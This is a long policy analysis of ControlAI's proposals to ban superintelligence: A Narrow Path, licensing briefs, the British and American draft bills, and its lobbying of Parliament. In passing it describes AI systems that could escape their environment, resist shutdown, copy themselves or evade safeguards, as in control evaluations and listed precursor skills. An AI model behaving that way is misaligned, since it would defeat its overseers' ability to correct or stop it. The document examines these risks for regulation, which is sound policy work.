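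Rushing thought a large problem outweighed this small benefit. The plan forbids AI to play "a major role" in improving AI, but nobody knows where a major role begins. Programmers often let an AI assistant write a whole function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, so it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its role is major. Rushing would call a program that searches for good training settings trivial, but a regulator might not. Laboratories would fight hard over every such case, because the rule obstructs their basic work. Rushing expected the boundary to end up either too strict for anyone to adopt or too weak to be useful, though he held this view only "semi-weakly".

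Miotti asked whether the condition still seemed too onerous, given that the policy enforcing it covers only "found systems". This is ControlAI's term for systems produced by mathematical optimisation, which Leahy calls grown AI. Miotti said this limited the rule to a very small part of all AI activity. A commenter then asked whether the definition would cover nearly every useful AI, including ChatGPT, since optimisation sets the weights of all of them. If so, the commenter thought, the rule was still fairly onerous.

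The commenter was right about the definition but was counting systems, while Miotti was counting activities. ChatGPT is a found system, and under the plan people could still use it to write letters or accounting software, but they could not give it a major part in building another found system. Rushing had complained about this last use. The definition exempts ordinary software that optimises other ordinary software, which nobody had complained about. It does not exempt a laboratory whose language model writes training code, because the laboratory is using one found system to improve another.

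Rushing underrates the benefit of the condition, though. The plan judges general intelligence mainly by computation, a measure that goes out of date whenever somebody finds a more efficient method. AIs doing research could find such methods faster than regulators could lower their thresholds. The ban therefore prevents even a careful laboratory that obeys the other limits from undermining them. What the ban gives up and what it prevents are both small while AI does little of the research, and both large once AI does most of it.

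So the plan needs this condition but still lacks a workable boundary for it. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that every law has edge cases and that courts would settle them. Courts do settle vague standards, but slowly, and the condition exists because AI development might move too fast for people to follow. Rushing would prefer a lighter version of the plan built on control evaluations, which test whether a developer's safeguards hold even when a model tries to evade them.

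### Phase 1: a watchdog and a shared laboratory

National bans would not last long if each country saw others racing ahead, so Phase 1 is meant to make them stable. It calls for stopping the spread of the most dangerous systems, an international structure to oversee them, ways for countries to verify each other's compliance, and benefits for those that join. ControlAI still expects a few countries to move first. Under its later lobbying strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, they adopt the measures at home and then build pressure for a treaty.

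A Narrow Path would rely mainly on two new international bodies. The International AI Safety Commission would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would track the world's stock of computing power, check that each member enforces the safety conditions and licenses its developers, and help members to monitor one another. The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) would be a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics. It would have the kind of security that governments use for military secrets, and its researchers would do more advanced work than any private company legally could. GUARD would share its results with member countries once it had shown that the results were safe.

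Miotti defends the nuclear comparison on the grounds that advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, much as a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and only a few firms can make them. The plan also caps the computing speed (FLOP/s) of each data centre, which is meant to delay any rule-breaker by years. He admits that the comparison fails in one respect, because an AI agent, unlike a warhead, acts by itself and may behave like an adversary.

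The interviewer raised the objection that a body able to stop everyone on Earth from building something would have authoritarian power. Miotti answered that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their back gardens either, and few feel oppressed by this. He also argued that restraint now would avoid worse intrusion later. If dangerous AI spread to every home, governments would have to watch every home to keep people safe. Today, he said, they need to watch only some large buildings and the supply of chips. This second argument holds as long as dangerous AI requires large buildings.

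He is less convincing about the alternatives. He said that if countries do not cooperate, one will have to force the others to stop, and that forcing a nuclear power means war. He cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning as evidence that rivals can agree, though he admitted that some states have broken their commitments. But other outcomes are possible, such as a long, uneasy race in which nobody reaches superintelligence. A government that expects one of those has less reason to sign a treaty.

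GUARD is supposed to give countries a reason to join. The interviewer asked why Nigeria, for example, should join if its economy might grow faster outside. Miotti answered that members would share in scientific discoveries and in AI that can do useful work. When the interviewer asked whether such discoveries would also be dangerous, he agreed that they would. A more powerful AlphaFold that covered most of chemistry and biology would not attack anyone on its own, but someone could misuse it to help design a new pathogen. GUARD would therefore release some of its work only to member governments. It may well be least able to share its most valuable results. It could reduce this problem by giving members a finished medicine and keeping the system that designed it, but they would then depend on GUARD for the next one.

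One reader of the plan saw GUARD as a version of the Manhattan Project that would aim for international stability and have its competitors banned. The reader suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions so that the industry would have something to gain. The money would help, but it would also give the world's only legal advanced laboratory a motive to release products early, which is much of what ControlAI dislikes about companies.

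### Phase 2: a science of intelligence

The last phase would develop the science of intelligence that Leahy says is missing. Miotti would start with metrology, the science of measurement, because current tests mostly rank AIs against each other, and some models have been trained on them. He compares this to temperature, which people once judged by putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot, before they built scales and a theory. He would begin just as crudely, by giving AIs the same jobs as remote workers and recording where they fail. With a mature science, regulators could find the level at which AI begins to overpower people and set a limit safely below it, as engineers do for the load on a bridge.

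The interviewer doubted that theory has to come first, since engineers built steam engines and saw them fail before the theory was developed. Miotti agreed that people can build AI without a theory, as they already do, but he said they cannot make it safe that way. The world recovers from an exploding factory and learns from it, but it might not recover from a superintelligence. He pointed out that even nuclear physicists, who had a theory, set off explosions far larger than they had predicted. Both men would start with experiments, but they disagree about whether the errors along the way would be survivable.

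Better measurement would lead to AI that is safe by design. Developers would specify exactly what a system must and must not do, then prove that it complies. Programmers already do this for some military helicopter and nuclear software, at great expense. Miotti would begin with core components, or with guarantees that hold only under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computing power and no internet connection. He mentioned work on a specification language for AI at ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, and thought narrow AI could speed up the proofs. Someone would still have to write the specification, and nobody has a description of "does not harm people" as exact as the one for a helicopter's controls, which have to respond correctly to a known set of inputs.

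In Miotti's account, politics would continue during this phase. Whoever controls transformative AI could automate huge amounts of labour and gain economic and military power, which is one reason the plan puts the most advanced research in an institution that has promised to share. People would also have to decide which jobs they do not want machines to do. He thinks political leaders should stay human but would leave the decision to a democratic process.

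### What the plan kept from the papers of 2023

Much of this design was a year old by the time ControlAI published it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had proposed giving this consortium a monopoly on advanced AI, with a moratorium for everyone else. Its researchers would first try to match models at about the level of GPT-4 with designs they could prove safe. They would move to more capable systems only if that worked, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. One candidate was "cognitive emulation", an approach Conjecture was then pursuing, which tries to keep systems predictable by having them imitate human reasoning. Scientists would work behind biometric locks on machines with no internet connection, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for revealing secrets.

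Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged three drawbacks. A monopoly might slow safety research, because many independent groups usually find more than one does. Open membership would make secrets harder to keep. Work on safer designs might also produce a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller opaque model, which, if it leaked, would make the largest opaque models even more powerful. GUARD inherits all three problems. The paper did not address whether any government would agree to the idea. By 2025 there were many similar proposals, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of them, lists MAGIC alongside a scheme for developers to pause together and a framework convention on AI.

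That autumn Miotti and Wasil added emergency measures, under which governments would practise using a "kill switch" every few months, for instance by working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Developers of large models below the global cap would have to provide positive evidence of safety, as in the nuclear industry. The American nuclear regulator aims for a power plant to add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' existing cancer risk. Miotti and Wasil misdescribe this as a less than 0.1 per cent chance of raising the risk at all. A nuclear engineer can try to calculate either figure, but for AI they could offer only illustrations, such as evidence that tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards would cost more than $100,000.

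*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty based on these ideas, borrowing from the agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. The treaty would ban AGI and superintelligence outright. States would also regulate any other system trained with more than 10^21 FLOP and prohibit any above 10^24. They would declare their large stocks of advanced chips, protect whistleblowers and set up an emergency hotline. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, which would have to fall as algorithms improved.

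Both thresholds were very low. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B would have crossed the lower threshold after about 8 billion tokens, a small part of a normal training run. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about twenty times the upper threshold. Since the draft forbids possession and use as well as development, governments that applied it literally would have had to withdraw GPT-4. The timetable was just as ambitious. Miotti and Wasil imagined most of the major AI powers signing within twelve months of the Bletchley summit. Twelve months after the summit, and a month after *A Narrow Path* was published, no government had adopted even a national cap.

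The plan keeps the shared laboratory, the inspectorate, the compute thresholds, the emergency shutdown and the promise to distribute benefits. In the draft treaty, a single agency enforces the rules, studies powerful AI and decides when the moratorium can end, so it would be judging the safety of its own research. *A Narrow Path* corrects this by giving the inspections to the commission and the research to GUARD. The four safety conditions also make the plan less dependent on compute thresholds, which matters over twenty years because a threshold that had to halve every year to keep up with better algorithms would fall about a millionfold in that time.

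The long-term goal also changed. Miotti's treaty would have let the agency lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Hausenloy and colleagues described their aim as "not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship". *A Narrow Path* ends with AI as a tool and has no stage at which anybody builds a superintelligence. GUARD would therefore have to stop its own research before reaching superintelligence, but it opens in Phase 1, and the science that could be used to determine where to stop comes only in Phase 2.

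## Licences, red lines and draft bills

In 2025 ControlAI condensed the national half of *A Narrow Path* into briefs of a few pages that its staff could leave with legislators. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* has British, American and country-neutral versions, which all propose a regulator that would license the largest AI projects and ban a few abilities in AI of any size. The bill that ControlAI drafted for the British Parliament in 2026 would instead make developing superintelligence a crime punishable by up to life in prison. It contains no licences or compute thresholds.

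### The three licences

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute in 2023 to study advanced AI. ControlAI proposes turning these institutes into regulators that could grant or refuse three kinds of licence.

A developer would need a training licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold that the EU's AI Act also uses to identify the riskiest general models. The developer would have to submit a detailed plan for limiting the model's risks, including how it would shut the model down if those risks became unacceptable. In the British and country-neutral versions, this plan has to match the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so the licence would make those commitments compulsory above the threshold. The threshold is lenient by ControlAI's earlier standards, since Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 would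 have prohibited any model trained with more than a tenth as much compute.

Cloud providers and data centres would need a compute licence to operate at more than 10^17 FLOP/s. They would have to track their chips and check who their customers are, with the customer checks similar to those banks use to prevent money laundering. A regulator could then find a large training run through the company supplying the computing power, even if the developer never applied for a licence.

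The application licence is for developers who build products on a licensed model. Without it, someone could take an approved model, make it much more capable and release the result without another check. Approval is automatic if the product does not significantly upgrade the model's capabilities, so most applicants would not have to wait. ControlAI's stricter American version would also require applicants to declare the product's purpose and the sectors where it would be used, and approval would be automatic only if the application closely resembles an existing licence. ControlAI added this because some leaders in Congress want to regulate AI sector by sector. A company might otherwise build a dangerous general-purpose model and ask for approval in one harmless sector.

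### Whom the thresholds would catch

The two thresholds are easier to understand as numbers of chips. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the numerical precision developers have usually used for training. A data centre with 100 of them reaches 10^17 FLOP/s and needs a compute licence.

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, the 100 chips do 4 × 10^16 useful operations a second and take 2.5 × 10^8 seconds, or about eight years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations. To finish in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer needs about 1.16 × 10^18 useful operations a second. With each chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, that takes about 2,900 chips.

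The compute licence therefore starts at about 1/29 of the hardware needed for a 100-day run at the training threshold. It would cover universities, banks and small hosting companies that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The training licence would cover far fewer organisations, but a well-funded start-up could still afford a run that requires one. At $2.50 an hour per H100, renting the 2,900 needed for 100 days would cost about $17 million.

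The gap makes sense because a single site just below the compute threshold would need eight years to train a model that requires a training licence. But 29 such sites working together could in principle do it in 100 days, and ControlAI does not explain whether a regulator would count one company's sites together. Nor does it specify how to measure a chip's speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, so using that speed would lower the compute threshold to 50 chips. Counting only the work that chips actually do, at 40 per cent of top speed, would raise it to 250. A board could settle such questions later, and it would also have to revise both thresholds as chips and algorithms improve.

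### Red lines below the thresholds

In the briefs, the four safety conditions of *A Narrow Path* become legal prohibitions, which campaigners often call red lines. The prohibitions apply to every model, regardless of how much computation went into it. ControlAI presents them as the "unacceptable risk thresholds" that governments promised in Seoul to identify, though the governments did not agree to these four.

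The briefs' wording differs from that of *A Narrow Path* in ways that would matter in court. *A Narrow Path* asks developers to predict what an AI will be able to do. The briefs ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. ControlAI's country-neutral version describes this as a robust argument that the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refused to do so could pass this test, though it might fail the one in *A Narrow Path*. The American version contains a stray negative that reverses the rule. It forbids developing an AI "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, would permit only systems that nobody can show to be safe. This is plainly a slip, but it matters because the brief is meant for legislative staff to copy from.

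The rule on escape also varies. The British and American versions say an AI "must not escape" its environment, so a developer would break the rule only if an escape happened. Only the country-neutral version follows *A Narrow Path* in saying that an AI "must not be able to escape", which rules out the ability itself. Every version would also let the regulator forbid an AI to use outside systems and networks, even with permission, if the extent of the access is unsafe by design. That would give the regulator some authority over ordinary AI agents that browse the web and operate other software for their users.

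Rushing's complaint about the ban on AIs improving AIs applies more strongly to the briefs. The plan forbade AI to play a major role in building found systems. The briefs omit the word "major" and cover all AI systems. They state that AI systems "should not improve or develop other AI systems", "particularly" systems that people did not write directly. Taken literally, this would stop a coding assistant from correcting a typing error in another AI's code, which Miotti had said should stay legal.

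An expert board, helped by a scientific advisory group, would set the thresholds and define the forbidden capabilities, and could order the shutdown of a model or application. Only the country-neutral version lists punishments. Under it, a regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its AI systems and prosecute it. None of the versions explains how a regulator would discover a forbidden capability in a small model. Its developer would have no licence and might own fewer than 100 chips, so neither licensing nor customer checks would reveal the model.

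### How the briefs vary by country

In Britain, the AI Security Institute would become an independent regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ControlAI says this would fulfil the government's promises to put the institute on a statutory footing and make AI companies' commitments binding.

The American version describes the regulator in much more detail. The regulator would sit outside the Department of Commerce, and a panel of commissioners would run it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The president would nominate the commissioners for staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. ControlAI suggests funding the regulator with fees from the companies it licenses, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration. It would accept placing the regulator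 in another department, such as Energy or Homeland Security, but advises against Defense and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. The expert board, rather than the commissioners, would have the power to order shutdowns, but the American version does not specify who would appoint the board.

The American version also differs in tone. It says specialised AI can "protect our warfighters", and it would have the regulator keep the president informed about AI's consequences for national security. Both compute thresholds are the same in all three versions.

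### The British draft: what counts as superintelligence

ControlAI had some form of bill ready before the autumn of 2026. According to its *Campaign Statement*, a page for British parliamentarians, ControlAI prepared a full draft with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. Labour had promised in its manifesto to regulate the companies building the most powerful models. Sobel complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, in December 2025, that the government had still not introduced a bill, and he asked for rules that would steer companies away from superintelligence.

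The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI wrote with Daniel Greenberg, defines an AI system as superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence.

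This spares a court from having to measure intelligence, but it also changes what the term covers from what most people have in mind. A system that outdid every scientist alive but could not get past the police and the army would be legal, while a narrow system for attacking military networks might not be. The definition also does not require the system to act on its own, so it could include a tool that is dangerous only when human attackers use it. ControlAI's earlier *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel supported, avoided this problem by defining superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upset international stability. A system would have had to meet all three tests.

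### Precursors

If *The Compendium* is right, a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. ControlAI therefore also proposes regulating what it calls precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants.

Resources are the measurable inputs to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one and could add others, and would then designate suppliers, starting with those that provide a large share of the national total. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one uses and, as far as they know it, for what purpose. They would also report regularly on their capacity. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. These duties are much like the customer checks in the compute licence, but the Home Secretary would probably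 never designate a university with 100 chips.

Skills are abilities that suggest an AI is getting close to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money and other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed drones

An AI counts as having one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently". It still counts as independent if a person merely signs off on its work or carries out its instructions. The Home Secretary would have to issue precautions to keep developers from materially improving these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, for example, and avoid rewarding the relevant behaviour in training. They would also have to manage abilities that are harmless in themselves but carry over to a listed skill. The Home Secretary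 would have to review the reasoning behind the precautions at least every six months, including the evidence that they restrict no more than necessary.

An accelerant is a scientific or technical goal that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names only one, automated AI research, and pursuing it carries the same penalties as developing superintelligence. This provision replaces the "major role" wording, which Rushing found hard to define. The offence applies where AI does AI research to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes goals, designs or methods that no person has specified or approved before each important stage.

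The new test is clearer for programmers. They could legally let an AI write most of the code if they decide what to build and approve the design before each stage. But the test may be too easy to satisfy. The section on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", while the section on automated research has no such rule. A laboratory might therefore comply by having its AI write a research plan each day and paying someone to approve it. The draft is stricter about hardware than *A Narrow Path*, which would have let Nvidia keep using AI to design chips. The draft counts designing AI chips as AI research, so Nvidia's British engineers would need to approve each stage.

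### The offences

Anyone who intentionally works to develop superintelligence, or to help others develop it, would commit an offence, as would anyone whose work shows "reckless disregard" for the risk. Deploying or operating a superintelligence would be a separate offence. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Each day the offence continues would count as a new offence and could bring a further fine. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and normally order their destruction.

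Suppose a London company trains a model to be a better programmer. Much of what makes a good programmer also helps in breaking into computers, so the model may well improve at hacking without human direction. If an expert would call that improvement meaningful, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. It then asks whether the company gave the risk due consideration, and whether a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have gone ahead. If the company ignored a relevant official precaution, that is enough to prove recklessness unless it has evidence to the contrary. If it followed every precaution, the result depends on what the court thinks a reasonable AI company does, which no court has yet had to decide.

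The draft would affect much more than superintelligence. People could keep using today's AI, but developers of general-purpose models would find it hard to improve them in Britain without some legal risk, because general improvements tend to improve the listed skills too. A security firm that builds an autonomous hacking tool to test its clients' defences would face more risk, because the draft treats work designed to improve a listed skill as work designed to help bring about superintelligence, even if the firm's intentions are good.

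Nor are voluntary codes and "self-regulatory commitments", which would include the responsible scaling policies that ControlAI opposed in 2023. In judging recklessness, a court would also have to disregard precautions meant to manage a superintelligence's risks rather than prevent its development, such as keeping a possible superintelligence in a very secure building.

The drawback is that developers can calculate before a training run whether it will exceed 10^25 FLOP, but not how much better the model will get at hacking. Under the bill, the penalty for misjudging this could be life in prison. ControlAI softens this with an accident-reporting scheme that would protect developers who had taken the prescribed measures, and with immunity for whistleblowers who act in good faith. The government would have six months after the bill became law to set up both, but the offences would take effect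 after three months.

### Who could stop a project

The Home Secretary would take over most of the powers that the briefs gave to a regulator and its board, and could delegate enforcement to a public authority. Inspectors could enter any premises except private homes and test an AI system without its developer present. The developer could not keep a record of the test, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass.

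A suspension notice could halt work if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that someone was breaking the law, or was likely to, and that this could contribute to a superintelligence. An emergency direction could be given without any breach if a listed skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that threatened national security and the direction was necessary to deal with the risk. The direction could last six months, and the Home Secretary could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. Anyone who ignored either order could face two years in prison.

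The draft gives the Crown no exemption, so a minister could not lawfully have the Ministry of Defence build a system that companies are forbidden to build. It does not cover work done wholly abroad. An American company could train a superintelligence in Texas without committing a British offence, as long as it did not deploy or operate the system in Britain. But the draft does cover any project with a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps in Britain, which could include a model that Google DeepMind designs at its London headquarters and trains on chips overseas.

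### The duty to seek a treaty

Since a British ban would not apply to most frontier developers, the draft obliges the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. The treaty should also restrict superintelligence's precursors, provide for inspections, let other states join later and include measures to bring in those that refuse. The government would have to host or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year. It would report annually to Parliament on the negotiations, and it would work with the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links Britain with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

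The minister would only have to try to negotiate a treaty. A court could tell whether the meetings had taken place and the reports had appeared, but it could hardly rule that the minister had negotiated without enough conviction. The choice of minister is odd, because the Foreign Secretary normally handles treaties. The government would also have to plan what the armed forces, police and intelligence services should do if somebody builds a superintelligence anyway. It would rehearse these plans every six months, much as Miotti and Wasil had wanted governments to rehearse a kill switch.

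### What Sobel introduced

Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, and the government declined to back it, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Parliament does not appear to have published the text, which is not unusual because an MP can present a bill with little more than a title and supply the rest before the main debate.

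The best evidence of what Sobel's bill contains is *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The definition it quotes matches the one in ControlAI's draft, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". It also describes controls on precursors, new offences with large fines or imprisonment, and a duty to seek an international agreement, all of which are in the draft. But ControlAI had released its draft by the day before, so the firm may have been quoting the draft rather than the bill. Sobel's bill very probably follows the draft in outline, but it is not yet possible to check whether it keeps the life sentence or the presumption about risk.

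Some changes to the draft would be welcome in any case. For instance, the section that sets the fine for ignoring official precautions cites the wrong subsection. The draft's definition of superintelligence also doesn't require any of the traits Sobel described in his speech to the Commons, where he called it "an entity in its own right" that could improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

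### The American bill

Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban superintelligence by criminal law, but like ControlAI's briefs and unlike the British draft, it adds something like licensing for systems below that level. Developers of advanced AI systems would need federal approval before deploying them, according to the Associated Press report of the bill's unveiling, carried in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

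| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the state's authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or can disempower humanity |
| What else would stop | Automated AI research; material improvement of listed skills | Development of advanced AI, until safety rules exist |
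| Who would enforce it | The Home Secretary | A new cabinet-level department |
| Maximum prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Maximum penalty for a company | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover or £18 million, plus daily fines and loss of the system | The "corporate death penalty" |
| International aim | A duty to seek a worldwide ban | A policy of seeking agreements, with export controls |

The British draft is harsher on individuals, while the American bill is harsher on companies, since "corporate death penalty" usually means the state dissolves the firm. The sponsors compare their 20-year maximum to existing American penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

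Sanders and Casar have not described superintelligence consistently. Their summary uses "match or exceed", while the announcement from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, uses "surpass human intelligence". The Associated Press also wrote "exceeds". The announcement also extends the ban to systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of those abilities, so the rest of the system could remain.

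The choice between "match" and "surpass" could determine whether existing products are legal. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, a ban on systems that match people would make Astra illegal and require the new department to oversee its destruction, while a ban only on systems that surpass people might still allow it.

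No public evidence shows that ControlAI helped write the American bill. Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions the group, and the supporters named in the Fortune report are a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Some contact is plausible. Pinsent Masons reported that ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, and Leahy runs its American office from Washington. But the bill would create a cabinet department under a single secretary, whereas ControlAI recommended a bipartisan commission to Congress. The British draft also lacks the bill's pause on advanced AI. Without evidence of a closer connection, the bill is better described as the work of allies than as ControlAI's own.

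## Lobbying legislators in the UK and abroad

ControlAI started lobbying the British Parliament in late 2024 with no contacts there, and less than two years later an MP introduced a bill that its staff had written. Under its method, the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP), staff draft specific policies against superintelligence, then explain the danger in person to every relevant legislator, minister, official and journalist, and ask each to take a public position. The plan is based on the assumption that ignorance is a bigger obstacle than disagreement. When the campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, Miotti said most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence and its dangers, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

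### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI describes its work as a funnel. An adviser writes to a parliamentarian, usually a stranger, to ask for a meeting. At the meeting, the adviser explains why superintelligence might cause human extinction, then asks the parliamentarian to sign a short campaign statement. Those who sign may later speak publicly in their own words. The last stage is action in Parliament, such as a debate, an amendment or a bill.

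An evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author has the best figures on how many people get through each stage, though much of its data came from ControlAI. About three advisers, from a total staff of 9 to 15, did the British briefings. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and 125 parliamentarians had signed. About 48.5 per cent of those who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

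That is a high rate for a cold approach, but the meetings cannot account for all the signatures. If each meeting was with one person, 160 meetings at that rate would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so supporters must have signed by email, or at the start of a meeting before anyone had briefed them. So more than a third of the supporters needed little persuading, at least in person.

Constituents add some pressure through ControlAI's web tool for writing to representatives and its mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May, and lgonza and the co-author attribute five to ten signatures to those emails. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two meetings. Some of the emails may also have helped advisers get meetings.

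Far fewer supporters speak publicly than sign. By May, the briefings had led to 20 public statements about extinction from superintelligence. ControlAI invites legislators who are willing to go further to introduce its draft bill, and the actor Stephen Fry urges MPs to do so in an endorsement published by ControlAI.

### What the supporters signed

The campaign statement calls for binding regulation and does not mention a ban, so signing it commits a politician to less than ControlAI's publicity suggests. Its sentence about extinction states only that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk a global priority, and a signatory need not agree with them. Labour promised this regulation in its manifesto, so Labour members were being asked to support their party's policy. The statement's strongest claim, presented as fact, is that superintelligent systems "would compromise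 national and global security".

In a letter dated 11 September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement.

| Date | Supporters | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
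| December 2025 | More than 100 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | The same |
| July 2026 | More than 125 | The same |
| 11 September 2026 | More than 70 | A ban on superintelligence |

The July figure comes from Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, and from an article by Sobel that month. The two kinds of support overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice. Stan names five signatories of the letter and mentions a group of unnamed former ministers. Of the five, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, are also on ControlAI's list of supporters, but the broadcaster Floella Benjamin is not.

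The totals also cover different legislatures. Of the 125 supporters in May, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland and could not have voted on the bill. Some of the 32 may no longer have seats, because Scotland and Wales held elections two days after that count. Since only MPs and peers signed the letter, the fair comparison is between its 70 signatories and the 93 supporters at Westminster. Support for a ban is then not far behind support for regulation, although 70 is only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

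ControlAI publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check the total, though the page lists one MP twice. The supporters include a former minister for AI, a former defence secretary, two bishops, several Greens, and MPs ranging from McDonnell on the Labour left to Sir Desmond Swayne on the Conservative right.

The legislators do not all want the same thing. Ahmed describes Luciana Berger, a Labour peer, as leading the campaign for ControlAI. Asked what success would look like, Berger first called for serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, then said the government should formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat and put guardrails in place. Berger also complained that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and is falling behind. These aims are compatible, since the campaign does not oppose ordinary AI, but a government could satisfy much of what Berger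 wants with subsidies and a declaration.

### Two debates and a kill switch

The first results in Parliament came in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, quoting a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future AI systems that might evade human control. Fairfax called superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Both were short debates of a kind that ends without a vote, but a minister must attend and answer, and the subject goes on record.

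In March Sobel and a group of Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs proposed the kill-switch amendment to a government cyber security bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

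Amending a government bill was shrewder than introducing a separate one, because a government bill has time set aside for it and will probably pass. The amendment's supporters need only win the argument, or a vote, on one point. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

### The progress of Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the superintelligence bill on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Sobel told the House that superintelligent AI would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Sobel also said "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, and the next sentence quoted by Pinsent Masons appealed to sovereignty. ControlAI had used the same theme for the kill switch, publishing an article by Sobel titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill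 switch".

The government had already refused to support the bill. Bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support, because the House gives them so little time.

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November but did not take place. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills for second reading that day, and Sobel's is not among them. Sobel most likely postponed it, as sponsors of such bills routinely do, but no new date appears to have been announced.

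A place on the programme would have been of little use anyway. Thirteen of the 22 bills were from the Conservative MP for Christchurch, on subjects from dangerous dogs to the privatisation of the BBC. The House has about five hours on such a Friday, and the first two or three bills usually take most of that time. Once time runs out, a bill can proceed only if no MP objects, and a government that opposes it can easily find an MP to object.

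### Lake's debate and the business committee

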